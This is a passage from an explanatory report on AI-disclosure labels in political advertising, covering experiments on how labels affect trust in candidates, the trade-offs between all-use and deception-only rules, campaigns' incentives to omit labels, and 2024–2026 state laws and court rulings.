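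*It Works When It Works* reports two further experiments with political images, which found only limited evidence of such an effect. Seeing labelled AI images made people more inclined to think that later, unlabelled ones were human-made, but it also made them more sceptical in general, and the two tendencies almost cancelled out. The labels also made people think humans had played a smaller part in creating an image, whether or not AI had made it. They did not change people's judgements of how truthful the images were, which conflicts with the results from Germany and from Wittenberg and colleagues.

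These experiments are about images rather than candidates, so they don't show whether labelling one candidate's ad makes a rival's unlabelled ad, or the rival, seem more honest.

### Which studies count as replications

A strict replication would repeat the NYU procedure with new participants, showing them political ads with the same two labels and asking for the same ratings of the candidates. None of the studies above does this. They differ from it in the following ways:

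| Study | What participants saw | AI label? | Closest measure to a candidate rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAPC Foundation | Political video ad | Yes, with different wording | Trust in the ad and its message |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Social media posts with images | Yes, several wordings | None; belief in the post |
| Wang and colleagues | News article | Yes, naming ChatGPT | None; accuracy of the article |
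| Gallegos and colleagues | Short policy message | Yes, naming an "expert AI model" | None; support for the policy |
| Jungherr and colleagues | Text about deceptive AI use | No | Opinion of the party |

The AAPC study is the closest to a replication. It used a different ad and label, and it partially replicates the finding that labelled ads seem less credible. The German experiment on images repeats part of the work by Wittenberg and colleagues in another country, and the British experiment retests earlier findings about AI labels on news. Both strengthen the case that labels can reduce belief in what people see or read, but neither provides direct evidence on the fall in the attacker's ratings, for which the evidence is still the NYU experiment.

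## What do the results mean for disclosure rules?

Most states that regulate AI in political ads require labels only on deceptive uses, the approach that participants in the NYU experiment liked least. Brennen told Marketplace that participants gave more support to labels on every use of AI and to a ban on deceptive uses. According to the Washington Post story quoted by Slashdot, participants in both parties wanted a disclaimer whenever an ad used AI, "even when innocuous". Neither account gives percentages, so they don't show how large the gap in support was.

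A deception-only rule may lose support among people who want to know about any use of AI and among people who think a faked confession shouldn't air at all, even with a label. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* found 80% support for labels on publicly distributed deepfakes and 80% support for banning campaigns from using deepfakes in their ads. If the same people answered both questions, at least 60% favoured both measures. But the questions were about convincing fakes of real people and events, so the results don't measure support for labelling other AI images, such as a sunrise.

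Participants in the NYU experiment wanted labels even on harmless uses of AI, but thought less of candidates whose ads carried them. Whether this is a flaw in the labels depends on what one thinks they are for.

### Is the loss of trust the purpose or the problem?

One view is that the lower ratings show that labels work. Engadget called the reaction "a pretty fair response" to politicians who use AI to mislead. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made a more neutral version of the argument when it proposed a notice on all broadcast political ads containing AI-generated content. Its proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have let campaigns use AI freely and left the public to evaluate the ads. If a label helps viewers evaluate an ad, some will presumably think less of the ad.

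This argument is strong for deceptive ads. A viewer who learns that an opponent never made the speech in an attack ad has good reason to trust the attacker less. The argument is weaker for harmless ads, where it depends on why the viewer objects. Someone who dislikes AI because it replaces actors and film crews can reasonably think less of a candidate for using it to draw a sunrise. But a viewer who takes the label to mean that the candidate's own speech is fake has drawn a false conclusion that the label helped cause. The NYU ratings don't separate these two reactions.

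In its comments opposing the FCC's proposal, the AAPC gave the example of two rival campaigns. One uses an AI tool to change its candidate's hair colour in a positive ad and must disclose it. The other runs an attack ad with deceptive stock photos and editing, but no AI, and discloses nothing. Viewers may then doubt the honest ad and trust the deceptive one.

The example counts against deception-only rules too, as long as those rules apply only to AI:

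| Ad | All-use rule | Deception-only rule for AI | Deception-only rule for any tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI changes the candidate's hair colour | Label | No label | No label |
| An editor changes it by hand | No label | No label | No label |
| Attack with deceptive stock photos and no AI | No label | No label | Label |
| Attack with a deceptive AI-made clip | Label | Label | Label |

Only a rule that ignores which tool was used treats both halves of the AAPC's example sensibly. Brennen made this argument in 2023 and again in 2026, when he told Jackson that what matters "is the deception that's happened". But officials would then have to decide which ads are deceptive. Political ads have always used unflattering photographs and selective quotation, so a rule covering all political ads would give officials far more to judge than a rule about AI.

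All-use rules avoid most of that judgement, but viewers learn less from the labels. Suppose that campaigns make 100 ads with AI, that 10 are deceptive, and that every campaign obeys the rules. Under an all-use rule, only one labelled ad in ten is deceptive, and most of the candidates who lose trust have deceived nobody. A deception-only rule would put labels on just the 10 deceptive ads. The AAPC also complained that the FCC's definition covered anything made with "computational technology", which could include nearly every modern ad. If every ad had a label, viewers couldn't use the labels to decide which ads to doubt.

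Full compliance is unrealistic, though, and noncompliance probably weakens deception-only rules more than all-use rules. A deception-only rule requires a campaign to admit that its own ad shows something false, and a campaign trying to fool voters has a strong reason not to. If eight of the ten deceptive campaigns omit the label, viewers see eight fakes with no warning. An all-use rule requires a less damaging admission, so more campaigns might comply, but none of the experiments tested this.

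### The incentive to leave the label off

A campaign that expects a label to reduce its support can avoid AI, or use AI and not disclose it. Not disclosing benefits the campaign when the expected loss from the label is greater than the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss. In New Mexico, for example, the civil penalty is at most $1,000 per violation and $20,000 in total, according to The Babylon Bee's *Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Supporting Memorandum* (2026). If a campaign thinks it has a one-in-twenty chance of paying $1,000, the expected fine is $50, which is less than even a very small loss of donations.

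Bad publicity could make getting caught much more damaging than the fine alone, and some states threaten heavier penalties. Montana's law, for instance, allows criminal prosecution. Many consultants also say that hiding the use of AI is wrong. In the AAPC survey reported by FiftyPlusOne, only 20% of Republican consultants, 11% of Democratic ones and 6% of nonpartisan ones thought it ethical to make an entire ad with AI without telling the public. With disclosure, the figures rose to 68%, 56% and 41%. But consultants may act differently in the last week of a close race than their survey answers suggest.

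In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) examined what campaigns disclose. They collected websites, emails and X posts from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 7.6% of 29,996 text samples as at least partly AI-written, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini flagged 6.1% of 104,562 images. The researchers searched the website text for disclosures and manually checked 505 randomly chosen X posts with flagged images. They found one disclosure on a website and none on the X posts, from either the candidates or the platform. With none in 505, the true share of such posts with a label is probably below about 0.6%.

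The image figure is less certain than it looks. The team tested GPT-5.4-mini on 340 images, half of which earlier researchers had classed as AI-made. The reported error rates imply that it wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 other images. At that rate, it would have flagged about 10% of the campaign images even if no campaign had used AI. It flagged only 6.1%, so it must have made such errors less often on campaign images, but false alarms could still account for a large part of the total. Some of the 505 posts may therefore have had nothing to disclose, though it's hard to believe that this was true of all of them. The model also missed about a third of the AI-made images in the test, and misses like these would make the figure too low.

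The study can't show that fear of the label kept campaigns from disclosing their use of AI. The researchers didn't judge which images were deceptive, so much of the material may have needed no label under most state laws. Some candidates may not have known that a contractor used AI. The study also left out video, the format in the NYU experiment. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that candidates have a reason not to comply, citing a 2026 experiment by Matthew Dempsey. In that experiment, voters who saw an AI disclosure on campaign materials rated candidates less authentic and trustworthy. That result also supports the NYU finding about candidates in general, but it isn't evidence about attackers in particular.

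There is little sign that campaigns are avoiding AI. Detected use rose between 2024 and 2025 in state legislative and US House races. Across all offices, candidates covered by a state AI law used about as much AI as other candidates. Federal candidates under such laws used slightly less, but the researchers caution that the laws may not be the reason. Incumbents' campaigns had about 20% less detectable AI content than challengers'. If a rule requiring labels on all AI use reduced trust in candidates, it would therefore hurt challengers somewhat more, and they are often less well known and have less money for a film crew.

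Researchers have trouble even finding the labels that do exist. Brennen and colleagues had to search the political ad archives of Meta and Google by hand for a small grey line reading "digitally created", because the downloadable data did not record whether an ad had an AI label. They had also partnered with the AAPC to collect examples from consultants, who sent very few. The researchers thought consultants might be reluctant to admit using AI because voters dislike it. The small number of examples is consistent with the incentive to hide AI, but busy consultants ignore many requests from academics anyway.

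If a label hurts the candidate who runs the ad, disclosure rules can also give the attacked candidate a reason to demand one. Axios reports in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* that New York Democrats asked election officials to investigate a Republican campaign for governor over an AI ad that allegedly lacked the required label. The Republican said the ad was satire. Such complaints may be justified, but a campaign can also file one just to damage an opponent.

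### Where the law stood in late 2026

Thirty states regulated AI in election materials by mid-2026, according to Jackson, though counts vary with the definition. Gueorguieva and colleagues found 26 states with relevant laws by the end of 2025. Of these, 24 required labels, but nearly all required them only on "materially deceptive" content. WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media* lists a broader California law, AB 2355, which requires political committees to disclose that AI generated or substantially altered an ad. It also describes a stricter Minnesota law, which bans deepfakes intended to hurt a candidate or influence an election, even if they are labeled.

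Federal courts have ruled against laws in three states:

- **California.** A judge blocked AB 2839, which prohibited knowingly distributing materially deceptive election content, in October 2024. In its later summary-judgment ruling in *Kohls v. Bonta*, the court held that the law discriminated by content and had to meet the strictest constitutional test. A separate law, AB 2655, fell in August 2025 because it conflicted with the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for users' posts.
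- **Hawaii.** In January 2026 a judge struck down a law against recklessly distributing deceptive media about candidates without a label. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the state had less restrictive options and that the law was too vague.
- **Montana.** On September 16, 2026, a judge barred officials from enforcing the state's deepfake law against a political committee and its treasurer, Dan Bartel. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* explains that the order protects only them, so the state can still enforce the law against others. As Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reports, it cleared the way for ads they had planned for the general election.

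Hawaii's required notice used almost the same wording as the Michigan label from the NYU experiment. The ruling doesn't bind courts in Michigan, but it shows how a challenge there might go.

Other cases have not settled the question. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, asked a federal court in August 2026 to block New Mexico's labelling law. It claims in its motion that the state's attorney general has conceded that the law is probably unconstitutional. In February 2026, an appeals court refused to suspend Minnesota's ban for the procedural reason that the challenger had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

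The federal government has largely left disclosure rules to the states. The FCC took comments on its proposal until September 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. The proposal would have covered radio, television, cable and satellite but not online platforms, and the AAPC warned that viewers might come to trust an unlabelled online copy of an ad more than the labelled broadcast version. In September 2026, Axios described federal legislation as "essentially nonexistent". Gueorguieva and colleagues mention a bill that Representative Shontel Brown introduced the following month. It would require altered or simulated video and audio of candidates to carry either a written disclaimer or an "AI" symbol modelled on the copyright sign.

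### Could the experiments matter in court?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that regulate political speech because of its content. The government must then show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. In the Montana case, the judge accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest but found the law too broad. In Hawaii, the judge pointed to fact-checking, media-literacy campaigns and existing laws on defamation and election fraud as alternatives.

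Deception-only rules leave most ads alone, which makes them look modest to a legislator, but they apply to speech because it is false, and the Supreme Court has refused to treat false speech as generally unprotected. An all-use rule doesn't depend on whether an ad is true, which might help the state defend it in court. However, it still compels political speech and applies to many more ads. The three rulings concerned laws aimed at deceptive content, so they don't settle whether all-use rules would survive a court challenge.

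Bartel's committee used AI in its mailers to show candidates with pride flags and pronoun pins, as symbols of bills they had supported. His lawyers, Monforton and Schulman (2026), argue in *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that Montana's required label would give readers the false impression that accurate claims about voting records were not "authentic or truthful". The NYU finding that labelled ads generally seemed less accurate gives this argument some support, because a notice about a picture may lead people to doubt everything printed next to it.

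Evidence that labels harm the advertiser could also strengthen a claim that a law favours one side. New Mexico's rule doesn't apply when the person shown has consented. The Babylon Bee argues that a candidate can therefore publish a flattering AI video of herself without a label, while her critics must label theirs. If labels lower trust in whoever uses them, the exemption puts her critics at a disadvantage.

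A state could use the same experiments in its defence. The effects on candidates were small, which suggests a light burden, and the image experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues found that labels reduced belief in misleading posts. But a state that stresses how many viewers overlook the label will find it harder to explain what the label achieves. The NYU results also concern fictional candidates, while the plaintiffs in Montana and New Mexico are a political committee and a satirical website. A judge might reasonably doubt that people react to a joke as they do to a campaign ad.

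No court appears to have based a decision on measured harm from labels. The expert evidence quoted from the Hawaii ruling is about fact-checking and media literacy, and the compelled-speech section of the Montana brief relies on earlier cases. Challengers may not need experiments, because under strict scrutiny the state must justify the rule. The size of the harm would matter more if a court applied the more lenient test used for some commercial notices, under which a requirement must not be "unjustified or unduly burdensome".

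### Wording, size and scope

The clearest lesson for wording is that a label should be true of every ad that must carry it. The Michigan label would be false on a real speech with an AI-drawn background, so it doesn't belong in a rule that covers every use of AI. The Florida label would be true of that ad, but vague. A more specific notice, such as "AI created the background in this video", might better protect advertisers who use AI harmlessly. None of the experiments tested such a notice, and Brennen told Marketplace that nobody yet knows how to word labels "to maximize benefits and minimize costs".

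New Mexico's required wording deserves particular caution because it is nearly identical to a notice that, in the AAPC Foundation's experiment, increased mistrust even of an ad made without AI. The phrase "manipulated or generated" covers both deceptive and innocent edits, and viewers can't tell which kind the campaign made.

The large labels that Campaigns & Elections described reduced trust, but people often missed the small ones. A legislature that wants people to notice the warning on a deceptive ad should therefore accept a larger penalty for the sponsor. On a harmless ad, a large label mostly adds to a penalty the sponsor doesn't deserve, so a small notice or a symbol like the one in Brown's bill makes more sense for a rule that covers all uses of AI.

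A notice's length matters for the same reason, and courts may consider it. The AAPC estimated that a spoken AI notice takes about four seconds, so the notice and the existing sponsorship statement would together use nearly eight seconds of a thirty-second ad. Monforton and Schulman say Montana's longer notice takes eight seconds by itself, more than half of a short radio ad. They also cite a federal appeals court that rejected a label covering 20% of an advertisement.

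The results support keeping prominent warnings for deceptive content and exempting trivial edits such as hair colour. Those rules alone would not give voters the wider disclosure that participants said they wanted, but states could provide some of it outside the ads. Brennen and colleagues suggest a yes-or-no field in ad archives that records whether a political ad used AI, and Gueorguieva and colleagues recommend that campaigns itemise their spending on AI. Journalists and researchers could then track all uses of AI without every harmless ad having to carry a warning. Few voters would look at these records, however, and unless platforms or regulators checked, a campaign could leave the field blank as easily as it could omit a label.
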